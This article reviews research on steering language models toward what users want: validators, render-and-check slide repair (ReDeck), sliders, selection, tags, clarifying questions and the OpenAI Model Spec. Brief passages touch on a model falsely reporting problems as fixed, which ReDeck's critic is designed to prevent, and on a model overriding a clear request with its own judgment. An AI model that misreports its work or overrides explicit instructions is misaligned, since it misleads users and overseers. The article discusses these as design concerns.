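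JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* criticises retries as expensive, slow and unreliable. That is a seller's argument for constrained decoding, and it is much stronger when p is 20% than when it is 92%. But retries don't guarantee compliance, so the developer has to decide what happens when the attempts run out. The software can show the user an error, show her the twelve-slide deck, or cut off the last four slides, which probably include the conclusion.

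A validator also checks only what the developer thought to check, which is why empty code blocks passed in Vasileva's tests. Similarly, a deck could pass a slide-count check with twelve slides' worth of text squeezed onto eight.

### Checking how the slides look

Software can't easily detect squeezed text from the words alone, because whether they fit depends on the font, the box and everything else on the slide. It has to render the slide as the user will see it.

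*ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this after every edit. Many earlier systems rewrote and rendered a whole slide or deck before criticising the result. By then, a slide could have several faults, and the model couldn't tell which change had caused each one.

ReDeck's editing model makes one small change at a time, such as resizing a box. The software renders the deck and reports the positions of the main elements and any text that overflows, overlaps or runs off the slide. The model can leave a fault in place for a while, since it may need to enlarge a box before it can move its neighbour. But when it submits the deck at the end of a round, the software applies a strict test. If V₀ is the number of layout faults at the start and V is the number now, the software accepts the deck only if

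V − V₀ ≤ 0

So the number of faults can't rise, but a deck that starts with six can still pass with six.

A separate critic, part ordinary code and part language model, checks the content and design of the whole deck between rounds. It keeps a list of problems that only it can mark as solved, so the editing model can't close a problem just by reporting that it's fixed.

Tian and colleagues had ReDeck and other systems make slides from 100 scientific papers. With GPT-5.4, they also compared different ways of checking the slides. The score is a model's judgement of how free the slides were of layout faults, out of 100:

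| How the system checked its slides | Layout score |
|---|---|
| No checks or repairs | 64.1 |
| Written criticism after each round | 68.2 |
| Criticism of screenshots after each round | 78.4 |
| ReDeck, with a report after every eight edits | 82.1 |
| ReDeck, with a report after every four edits | 87.4 |
| ReDeck, with a report after every edit | 91.5 |

Frequent measurement clearly helped, but more criticism did not. The critic has 237 possible checks and normally uses three to five per round. When it used all 237 in every round, the layout score dropped to 62.8 because the model broke the layout as it kept responding to minor complaints about style.

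The layout reports also needed the critic. With the reports alone, the layout score was 80.2, and the deck scored lower than the unrepaired draft on how well it organised its information.

ReDeck took about an hour and cost $1.74 per deck, 8.5 times as long and 14.5 times as much as DeepPresenter, the research system described earlier. DeepPresenter's layout score rose from 66.8 to 78.0 when Tian and colleagues gave it roughly ReDeck's budget. A cheaper version of ReDeck, which gives most of the work to a smaller model, cost $0.28 and scored 89.8.

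The same team designed both the critic and the benchmark, which may have favoured ReDeck. But when three people compared its decks with DeepPresenter's without knowing which was which, the majority preferred ReDeck's in 33 of 45 cases. The evidence that the method improves slides is therefore fairly good. However, ReDeck takes an hour to make eight slides, and few people will wait that long.

### What software can guarantee, check or only request

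Some common requests sort as follows:

| Request | Best available method | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly eight slides | Guarantee | A schema with eight entries, or a program that makes eight slides | The slides may be thin or repetitive, or omit sections |
| A section called "Costs" | Guarantee | A required field with a fixed title | The section may contain nothing useful |
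| Highlighted passages word for word | Guarantee | A program copies them from the report | The software may not be able to read the highlighting |
| Never use the word "synergy" | Guarantee or check | Block the word, or search the finished text | The model may use a synonym |
| All text fits on the slides | Check | Render each slide and measure it | The repair may remove something important |
| A friendly tone | Rough check | Another language model judges the text | The judge may be too lenient |
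| "Make it persuasive" | Request | The prompt | The audience may not be persuaded |

Even a simple guarantee, such as keeping a banned word out of the output, can be awkward to enforce. Nguyen and colleagues suggest constrained decoding and tried it in a preliminary experiment. But a word can consist of several tokens, and a rule against "art" mustn't block "chart". Anthropic's schemas don't support the pattern features that developers normally use to match a whole word. It is often easier to search the finished text and generate it again if the banned word appears.

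Blocking words in software is most useful for the words a model is most likely to use, since Rana found that it often uses them even when told not to. Blocking can reduce these failures to zero, but if a blocked word is the right answer, the model has to write something worse.

A friendly tone is harder to check because there is no fixed rule for it. A language model can catch an obviously hostile slide, but Goldstein and colleagues found that such judges can be too lenient. Tian and colleagues left subjective scores out of ReDeck's reports on individual edits because the scores were too inconsistent to guide the edits.

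A developer can replace part of a vague request with rules that software can check. If the request is to make a slide deck persuasive, the rules might require the cost savings on the second slide and a request for a decision on the last. Following these rules could improve the deck but wouldn't guarantee that it persuades anyone.

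## Do sliders, selection and direct editing give users more control than typing?

A user with a twelve-slide deck can delete four slides by hand without having to describe the change or ending up with nine slides instead of eight. But deleting slides won't condense ten sections into six slides, so she may still want the model's help with that.

Researchers have built many tools that let people steer a model with less typing. The tools differ in what they replace:

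- With selection, the system offers several versions and the user picks one, so she doesn't have to describe what she wants.
- With sliders and menus, she sets a value instead of searching for an adjective such as "shorter" or "slightly less formal".
- With tags and prompt objects, software splits her request into parts that she can change separately.
- With pointing and direct editing, she acts on the part of the result she wants to change, so she doesn't have to say where it is.

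### Picking a picture instead of describing it

Vafa and colleagues tested selection with their copying task, in which people try to reproduce a picture that the model has made. They recruited 500 people and used one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the method needs access to a model's internal workings. Everyone typed a prompt for the first of five attempts. For the other four, some people rewrote the prompt, while the rest couldn't change it and instead chose each time between their current picture and two variations of it.

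The software makes a variation by changing the random noise that the picture starts from. If z is the noise behind the current picture and ε is fresh noise, the new starting noise is

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s sets the size of the change. When s is 0.1, the new picture starts from nearly the same noise as the old one. When s is 1, the picture is made from scratch using the same prompt. If the changes are too small, choosing between the suggestions doesn't bring the user closer to the picture she wants, but if they are too large, she loses the parts that were already right.

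Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to choose the size of the change in each round:

1. A simulated user starts with a person's prompt and a goal picture.
2. In each round, the program picks one of ten values of s, and the model makes two variations.
3. The simulated user picks the picture that similarity software rates as closest to the goal.
4. After four rounds, the program receives a reward equal to the improvement in similarity between the first picture and the last.
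5. The program updates its estimates of which sizes work best in each round, then tries again with another picture.

Training took 60,000 of these practice runs. The program learns only how big a change to offer and when. It never uses the goal picture to choose the size, so it can also work for real people, whose goals are in their heads.

The researchers then compared the methods on varied pictures and on geometric tile patterns, which are hard to put into words. The gains are on a similarity scale that goes up to 1:

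| How people steered | Varied pictures: last better than first | Average gain | Tile patterns: last better than first | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing among untrained suggestions | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing among trained suggestions | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The claim that selection more than doubles improvement refers to average gains, which are small. But the gains measure how close people came to the goal, and few studies of such tools measure this.

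The comparison somewhat favors selection. People who were choosing could reject both suggestions, so a bad suggestion didn't have to lower their score, whereas a bad fifth prompt lowered the score of people who typed. Hu and colleagues found that being able to reject a bad change helps on its own. People who chose also saw eight new pictures, while those who typed saw four. The same software guided the training and scored the results. A fairer test would show two pictures for each new prompt and let people keep their best one so far.

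The training itself may have helped less than it seems. For the varied pictures, the difference between trained and untrained suggestions is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that training helped is a little stronger for the tile patterns.

Selection also works best when people can compare the options at a glance. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, studied MindSpan, a research tool that helps people explore many ideas for an app before generating any screens. Twenty-four designers and product managers used both MindSpan and Stitch, a Google tool that turns a typed prompt directly into a polished design. They gave MindSpan a median rating of 5.5 out of 7 for encouraging them to compare alternatives, and Stitch 3.5. But 11 of them described problems previewing the ideas, because each app has several screens.

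Slide decks have the same problem, because a user has to look through 32 slides to choose among four eight-slide decks. Selection also can't help if every option has the same fault. For example, if the model gives each section its own slide every time, all four decks will be too long.

### Sliders in place of adjectives

Adjectives are a clumsy way to ask for a certain amount of something. After asking a chatbot for a shorter text, one participant in a study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." Their paper, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, describes a tool they built that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. If the prompt asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs with a table, "funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter, and the table gets an on/off switch.

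To make the slider work, the software computes the probability of each possible next token with and without the word "funny" in the prompt. If a token has probability p₀ without the word and p₁ with it, a slider set to λ makes the new probability proportional to

p₀ × (p₁ / p₀)^λ

At 0 the word has no effect, and at 1 it has the same effect as in an ordinary prompt. The slider goes up to 3. If "funny" raises the probability of the token "glitter" from 1% to 2% at a setting of 1, a setting of 3 raises it to 8%, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

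The slider gave finer control than putting a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Ideally, a one-point change on the seven-point scale would change the text by one point. According to a language model's ratings of the texts, the average change was 0.61 points with the slider and 0.32 with the number in the prompt. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 12 daily users of chatbots to reproduce emails and explanations that the researchers had written. Each person did one task with the controls and another in an ordinary chat with the same model. Raters who didn't know which tool had produced a text checked it against four requirements. On average, people met 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 with chat alone.

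The controls brought people closer to the goal, but only modestly. The test also suited the tool, because the researchers built the target texts from settings such as a formal tone or a manager as the reader, and the tool turns these kinds of preference into controls.

People's sense of control rose from 4.08 to 6.25 on a seven-point scale, far more than their scores did. A study that measures only how much control people feel could therefore make an interface look much more effective than it is.

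A slider made from a word in the prompt doesn't help users who can't think of the word. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a tool that suggests the words. It has a model write 30 versions of a text and finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most between them. Another model names these directions, and up to three become sliders. When the user moves a slider, the tool pushes the first model's internal activity in that direction while the model writes a new draft.

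For a description of a thunderstorm, the tool offered sliders called "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance". One participant, who wanted the storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, liked "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. Sliders like these may therefore help people bridge the gulf of envisioning.

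A list of suggestions from a chatbot might provide much of the same benefit. Eight other people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names that GPT-5.6 Luna suggested. They judged 81% of DimSteer's names and 84% of the chatbot's useful, but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected.

In the main study, the 16 participants revised short texts both with the sliders and by typing. The sliders cut the average time per task from 5.7 minutes to 3.2 and the median effort rating from 6 to 2 out of 7. Participants had no target text, so the study couldn't measure how close they came to a goal. They reported no reliable difference between the two methods in how well the text matched what they had in mind.

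Nine participants felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typing. They split evenly on which they would rather use for their own writing. The tool also accepts typed requests, but Mallavarapu and Gu had told participants to rely on the sliders in that part of the study, which probably made the tool feel more restrictive than it would in normal use.

Sliders can have side effects too. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 when asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. Thirteen of the 16 participants used a view that marked the differences between drafts, so they could at least see what else had changed. Chang and colleagues found that typed requests also had side effects.

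### Splitting a request into parts

In a chat, a new instruction adds to the old ones without replacing them. *OOPrompt* (Xu, Ma and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that stores a request as separate properties. "Plan a trip to Los Angeles" might have properties for the destination, the traveller's interests and the schedule. The user can edit or delete each one, attach examples to it, or divide it into smaller parts.

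After each change, the software can write a complete new prompt and send it to the model without the earlier conversation. This should help with superseded instructions, because "ten slides" disappears from the request when the user changes the number back to eight. It automates the fresh start that Laban and colleagues recommend, with the same drawback that the user loses anything she liked in the old replies.

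The evidence that people benefit is thin. Eight people compared OOPrompt with ordinary prompting, and all had taken part in an earlier study that shaped the tool. Seven preferred OOPrompt for planning a retreat for 50 people. Five found it more efficient for reporting a delayed project to colleagues, a manager and an angry stakeholder. But all eight tried ordinary prompting first, so they had already thought about each task before using OOPrompt. Xu and colleagues chose this order because using the tool first would have taught people what to include in their prompts. They interviewed the participants about their preferences and didn't score the results.

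Another task was to argue for one side in a dispute over whether to buy stocks or travel the world. OOPrompt helped little with this because participants found it hard to break an argument into properties and mostly typed long sentences into the tool. Separate properties can also conflict. In the earlier study, one person changed a story's ending from good to bad but forgot to change its "humorous, happy" tone.

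*Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to slide decks. In its system, IntentTagger, the user steers the deck with tags, which can be keywords or hold content from a document or an image. Some tags apply to the whole deck and others to a single slide, and the user can adjust them with menus and sliders. The user with the highlighted report could put the highlighted passages into tags, so the software wouldn't need to recognize the highlighting.

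Twelve people tried IntentTagger and, for some tasks, the AI features of a commercial slide product. They felt more in control and more satisfied with the tags than with the chat and design-gallery tools. A design gallery is a form of selection, so offering people variants doesn't always make them feel in control. These ratings describe how the tools felt to use, so they are weak evidence that the decks came closer to what people wanted. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people's sense of control rose much more than actual scores did.

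### Pointing at the result

Someone who types "make the second box on slide 3 smaller" relies on the model to find the right box. If she clicks on the box first, the click identifies which one to change.

*DirectGPT* (2024) was an early system to apply this approach to language models. According to Gmeiner and colleagues, it keeps generated objects in view, lets users limit a prompt's effect to one place through physical actions, and stores reusable prompts in a toolbar. Zhang and colleagues say it turns people's edits into operations on the prompt. The user therefore shows the system where to make a change, but a model still interprets what the change should be.

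Selecting part of a document can prevent unwanted changes elsewhere if the software enforces the selection. Suppose the user selects slide 3 and asks for a more cheerful version. If the program replaces only slide 3 in the file, the other slides stay the same whatever the model writes. Another program could look identical on the screen but just add "change only slide 3" to the prompt, in which case the model may change other slides too.

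Editing without a model is more predictable still. When the user deletes a sentence or drags a box, the program does exactly that. Retyping one heading is quicker than explaining the change to a model, but rewriting every slide by hand for a new audience could take all afternoon.

Tools might also combine pointing with sliders. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues wanted to select some text and have the tool "tell me which widget can adjust that". People would then not have to guess which slider affects a sentence they dislike.

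### What a control does underneath

A control, such as a box for the slide count, may set a value that a program enforces, or it may only add words to the prompt, which is as unreliable as typing them. Users often can't tell which it does.

A control's appearance can mislead users about how it works. In the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, the slider for "funny" acts directly on the token probabilities, but the counter for "3 paragraphs" only changes the number in the prompt. The counter therefore has no more power over the model than a typed request, even though people would expect it to be exact and the slider to be approximate.

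| Control | What it changes | What the user can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A counter that rewrites the prompt | The words the model reads | No more than if she typed the number |
| Tags or prompt properties | The words or content the model reads | An up-to-date request, which the model may still not follow |
| A style slider like those described above | Token probabilities or internal activity | Usually more or less of a quality, perhaps with side effects |
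| Picking a variant | Which version the software keeps | The version she saw, until she asks for another change |
| A slide count that a program enforces | The number of slides in the file | Exactly that many slides, good or bad |
| Editing by hand | The file itself | Exactly the change she made |

A control that only rewrites the prompt can still be useful because it shows the current setting, saves typing, and can suggest options the user hadn't considered. But it isn't a reason to be more confident in the result. No exact setting makes a slide less gloomy, so a slider for gloom would have to work through the model.

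Speed also affects whether a control feels direct. In DimSteer, the model took about 15 seconds on average to produce a new draft after someone moved a slider, so using one was more like sending another message than turning a volume knob. The sliders still saved time overall, probably because people didn't have to work out what to type.

### Where typing does as well or better

People can use a chat box without learning any controls, and they can type requests that the designers didn't foresee. For example, a presentation tool might have a slider for formality but no control for "assume the finance director already hates this idea".

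Eight of the 12 participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Five of them also typed new requirements into the prompt when the tool had no control for what they wanted. In DimSteer, people who preferred typing valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want".

The comparison of MindSpan and Stitch comes closest to testing forms against free text. MindSpan's form asks for the context, user, goal and tasks before it suggests any designs, while Stitch has an ordinary prompt box. Participants spent 20 minutes with each tool, designing an app to manage work stress or to plan weekends with children. They rated how clearly they could state their requirements, how well the tool seemed to understand them, how easy it was to give details, and whether the input method made them consider things they might have missed. Chen and colleagues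 found no significant difference between the tools on any of these ratings.

Nineteen of the 24 participants found free text more appealing, mostly because it was easier to start with. Filling in the form took an average of 5.9 minutes, about a third of the session. One product manager did not want to think about the details the form required "before visualizing something". But others found that the form improved their thinking, including a designer who hadn't separated the user's goals from the user's tasks until filling in both.

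The study measured ratings, and the tools also differed in how they explored ideas and how polished their designs were. Disappointment with MindSpan's rough drawings may have lowered the ratings for its form. Free text also had problems. When some participants asked Stitch for a large change to a finished design, such as adding a map view, it ignored the request or produced something irrelevant. No participant started again with a new prompt to try a different design.

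If designers can't foresee every request, the model could build a new interface for each one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Claude 3.7 in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. When someone asks how to learn the piano, for example, the system can create a practice tool instead of writing a long answer. It plans the screens and what each button does, then writes the code. A model scores the result against criteria written for that question, and the system revises it for up to five rounds.

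The researchers first tested the system on 100 questions written by Claude 3.7. Human raters preferred the generated interface to Claude's ordinary chat answer in 84% of cases and the chat answer in 12%. They also preferred it to GPT-4o's chat answers, by 69% to 30%. In a second test, which is probably a better guide to everyday use, 76 people brought 380 questions of their own, and the interface's lead narrowed to 50.8% against 41.1%, with the rest tied.

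Chat was competitive on questions about advanced machine learning, where half of the preferences were for the generated interface. It also did well on simple how-to questions, for which an interactive tool can take more effort than it saves. Generating an interface could take several minutes. The study is weak evidence about control because it measured which answer people preferred, not whether they could steer the system towards something they had in mind.

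Typing and controls can also work together. Several DimSteer participants wanted to type requests and use sliders in the same session, and MindSpan's users often suggested starting with free text and adding structure later. With the tool built by Zhang and colleagues, people already type a prompt and then turn parts of it into controls. The rise from 83% to 90% in their study is therefore evidence for adding controls to a prompt, but little evidence about the effect of removing the prompt box.

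## Is the limit in natural language itself or in present systems?

The user with the twelve-slide deck could blame English, herself or the model. English may be too imprecise for controlling a machine. She may not have known what she wanted until she saw a deck she disliked, in which case no wording would have been enough. Or her request may have been fine and the model failed to follow it, so she can wait for a better model.

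### Dijkstra's case against English

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay from the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that instructing machines in English would make life harder. Computers then carried out even obviously mistaken instructions, and some people blamed the formal languages that programmers had to use. They hoped a machine that understood English would take over part of the work.

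Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can add work for both person and machine rather than just divide a fixed amount differently between them. This was why people had come to prefer "narrow interfaces".

He argued from the history of mathematics that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern science became possible only after people like Descartes and Leibniz designed their symbols. Symbols follow a few simple rules, which exclude a lot of nonsense that is easy to write in English. He considered them a privilege because they let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He guessed that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time working back to a formal system.

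He also suspected that machines programmed in English would be as hard to use as to build. That suspicion has held up poorly, since people with no training now get useful work out of them. His preference for narrow interfaces has held up better. A developer who needs exactly eight slides writes the number into a schema, which is the kind of formal notation he had in mind. But he was writing about programs, where one wrong symbol can ruin the result, and a slide deck can be good in many ways.

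### How many decks fit the request?

The user asked for eight slides that feature the highlighted passages, with no photographs. Suppose a title and an agenda take two of the slides, and the report's ten sections go on the other six, in order, with no section split between slides. There are 126 ways to group them. Each of the six slides can have a chart, a diagram or no picture, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If the deck can either quote the highlighted passages or summarise them, the total is

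126 × 729 × 2 = 183,708

All of these decks satisfy her request, and the model hasn't yet chosen a font or written a sentence.

The number of possible decks is weaker evidence of a limit in natural language than it seems. She would be happy with many of these decks, and English can easily distinguish them. For example, "Put sections three and four on one slide" is clear. Eighteen well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one deck, because 2¹⁸ is 262,144.

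But she can't specify everything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers pursue accuracy until their map is as large as the empire. A prompt that fixed every detail of a picture might have to be as large as the picture. A good prompt leaves out unimportant details, but problems start when it also omits something that matters.

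None of the 183,708 decks has twelve slides, so vagueness can explain why she got a dull deck but not why she got a long one. It also can't explain the failures in Vasileva's tests, where every constraint was precise enough for a program to check.

### What people leave out

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people add when they rewrite a request. The researchers collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a long report with citations. They kept the cases where someone rewrote a question after reading the answer. Of 203 final questions, 176 contained information missing from the first version. The first version lacked the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in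 33%.

These figures don't show how often people leave things out, because the sample contains only questions that somebody chose to rewrite. They also don't show whether the researchers already knew the missing information when they first asked. Someone who adds "in Europe" may have meant Europe from the start or decided on it after seeing how much there was to read. The missing technical terms are perhaps the best evidence that people learn what to ask for by reading an answer.

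But people leave things out even when they can see the goal. Pranav M R and colleagues gave 76 people pictures to reproduce, with unlimited time to look at each one. The first prompts had a median length of 74 words, but they still omitted enough that questions from a model improved the result, so a system can fix this kind of omission with questions.

It's harder to help a user who hasn't decided what they want, which is part of what Subramonyam and colleagues call the gulf of envisioning. No wording can express a preference the user hasn't formed, though seeing a quick draft may help them form one. But indecision doesn't explain why a model misses a slide count the user has stated.

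### How well do models guess?

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only some of the requirements, and programs or language models checked the answers against all of them.

In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest, at 70.7%, for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. It was only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather. When a model gives travel advice, leaving out a monsoon warning is a bigger problem than leaving out a summary.

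The guesses were also unstable. When a company updated its model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% of their accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A user who relies on a model's good guesses may therefore get different results from the same prompt after an update.

Stating every requirement can also make a model less likely to meet each one. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. For Llama, Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.8%, partly because they left out things the model did anyway. Omitting a requirement can therefore be sensible, but a user would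 need to know what the model does by default to choose well.

Wen and colleagues removed details from complete questions, gave the incomplete versions to three research agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4, and scored the answers against the original questions. Removing the scope or replacing technical terms with vaguer ones usually lowered the scores substantially, while removing preferences mattered less. The citations still supported the claims about as well as before, so a user might not notice that the answer addressed a slightly different question from hers.

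### Which results can a conversation reach?

*GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit developed mainly at Apple, treats a conversation as a control process, like steering a robot. The opening prompt is the initial state, x₀. At each turn, the user gives an input u, the model produces an output x, and a program measures a property y of that output. In the paper's example, a user wants a string of five characters. The model first returns eight characters, then "Cake" after the user corrects it, and "Cakes" after a second correction.

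The reachable set is every value that some series of inputs can produce after t turns:

R(x₀, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, u_(t−1) give y_t = y}

A model is controllable over a range of values if users can reach all of them from every opening.

Nobody can try every input, so the toolkit samples them. It sorts the possible values into N bins and ignores any bin that comes up with a probability below p. Suppose a tester runs m conversations, where

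m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample includes every bin that isn't negligible. For slide counts from 1 to 20, with p and δ both set to 0.05, this takes 117 conversations. If none of them produced an eight-slide deck, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such conversations would.

To estimate controllability, the toolkit repeats this from many openings and keeps only the values it reached from all of them. The method works for any model because it needs no information about the model's internals.

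However, the guarantee covers only the kind of inputs the tester sampled. A better prompt might still produce eight slides, so the method can show that one way of prompting fails, but not that the limit is in language itself.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a target formality score between 0 and 1. After a miss, the model received its score and the target score. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was controllable over the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were controllable over the full range, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. The models often overshot the target, even after receiving both scores.

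Larger versions of Qwen3 did better, but without examples, even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested formality by about 0.25. Random scores would miss by 0.33 on average. In a test of four image models, the best was typically off by 3.5 objects when the prompt asked for 0 to 20. Image models were even worse at putting an object where the prompt asked.

The requests and corrections were numbers, but "formality 0.3" has an exact meaning only in the scoring program. A model without examples has to guess the scale, which may be why examples helped so much. On a task with an obvious scale, the length of a string, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect. The results therefore don't show that precise language is no help. All the language models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are a better guide to the method than to current products.

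### Do models ask when something is missing?

Liu and colleagues point out in their account of mismatched intent that even a better model can't read what the user never wrote. It can ask about what is missing, though, as people do all the time. Laban and colleagues note that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who was the president?", for example, depends on the year. Most models recognised many of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but the models nearly always answered when given only the question. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of ambiguous questions.

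Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers and so teaches models not to express uncertainty. That is plausible, but saying the models knew which questions were ambiguous overstates the result. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls questions ambiguous often enough will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't tell the difference. The prompt also told the models to answer, which gave them little reason to ask for clarification.

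The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested behaved the same way. Most often they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This may be because agents are more likely to notice the gaps that are hardest to fill, so stating an assumption probably isn't harmful in itself.

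Training can make models ask for clarification more often. In one benchmark, an agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Ordinary models' reluctance to ask therefore looks like a product of their training, and developers could probably reduce it a good deal.

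### Does asking help?

A question is useful if the answer would change what the model makes. Pranav M R and colleagues define its value as

V = E[max_y E(U(y) | answer)] − max_y E(U(y))

Here y is a possible output and U(y) is how much the user would like it. The first term is the highest expected U(y) the model can achieve after receiving the answer, and the second is the highest it can achieve now.

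Suppose the model assigns equal probability to "feature" meaning quoting the passages or summarising them. The user would rate the right deck 10 and the wrong one 4. Guessing gives an expected rating of 7 and asking gives 10, so the question is worth 3 points. If the wrong font would only lower her rating from 10 to 9.8, a question about fonts is worth 0.1 points by the same calculation, and probably isn't worth her time.

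The user also has to be able to answer the system's questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete software requests, found that answerable questions tend to be about behaviour people can observe rather than the program's internal state. By that standard, "Which section matters least?" is a better question for the slide user than "Which schema should I use?"

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had another model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what Qwen asked. They rewarded Qwen according to the share of hidden details its final description included.

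When Qwen could ask one question per hidden detail, that share rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, the share stayed around 14% after training. So the model had learned to ask good questions but was no better at guessing. This also counts against the idea that language is the limiting factor, since Qwen received the missing details in ordinary sentences. The test was favourable, though, because the goal was itself a written description.

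The 76 people then tried both versions, each of which kept asking questions until the person chose to stop or reached 15 questions. With the trained version, people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The dialogue increased the picture's similarity to the target by 0.016 with the trained version, nearly double the 0.0085 with the untrained one, though both gains were small on a scale that goes up to 1.

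In the simulated tests, trained models that could choose when to stop asking questions usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The human study gave every participant a fixed target, so it doesn't show how well questions work for people who are still deciding what they want.

### When the model goes beyond the words

The other remedy is to infer what the user wants. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec says its models' behavior should be based on faithfulness to human intent, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer people's intentions and preferences.

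This could help with an ambiguous instruction such as "feature the highlighted passages", but it is riskier with a clear one such as "eight slides". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI acknowledges that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what she really wants risks paternalism. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a decision she has already made.

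By that standard, if eight slides seem too few, the model should still make eight and mention that twelve would be easier to read. If it makes twelve instead, the user can't tell whether it miscounted or departed from her request to improve readability. A program that counts slides would help with a miscount, but in the other case she may need to tell the model that eight is a firm limit.

Mowshowitz welcomes the Spec's discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. "Eight slides, and don't leave out anything important" could easily be a difficult case. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. There seems to be no published measure of how often models override a clear request in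 favor of their own judgment.

### What should happen as models improve?

| Where the limit lies | What should happen with better models |
|---|---|
| In language | Precise requests work, vague ones keep disappointing people, and anyone who needs exact results uses formal notation |
| In what users know | People keep revising, even when every draft does exactly what they asked |
| In the models | Clear requests stop failing, with no change in how people write them |

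The prediction about models has already held for long lists of required keywords, which newer models handle far better even though the lists are still written in plain English. Models still fail at other clear requests. Even GPT-5.5 often breaks at least one constraint when given several, and when a user gives a request in pieces, newer models' performance drops only somewhat less than GPT-4o's.

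If the prediction about language means that models should follow precise instructions better than vague ones, it fits the evidence poorly. Xu and colleagues found that models followed instructions about persona and audience better than exact format constraints. But an output can satisfy a vague instruction without being what the user had in mind. As models get better at following stated instructions, a growing share of the remaining failures should come from requirements that users left unstated.

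The study by Wen and colleagues shows early signs of this. The agents that did best on complete questions generally lost the most when information was missing, though they also had higher scores to lose, and the study tested only three agents. However, Yang and colleagues found that stronger models guess unstated requirements somewhat more often, and models that ask good questions would have less need to guess.

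The prediction about users is the hardest to check, because most experiments give people a fixed target or score the output against a finished request. A better test would have people work on their own projects with models of different generations. After each draft, they would say whether their next change corrected a model error, added something they had forgotten to mention, or came from changing their mind. If better models reduced only the corrections of model errors, waiting for the next model would do little for people who discover what they want by looking at drafts.
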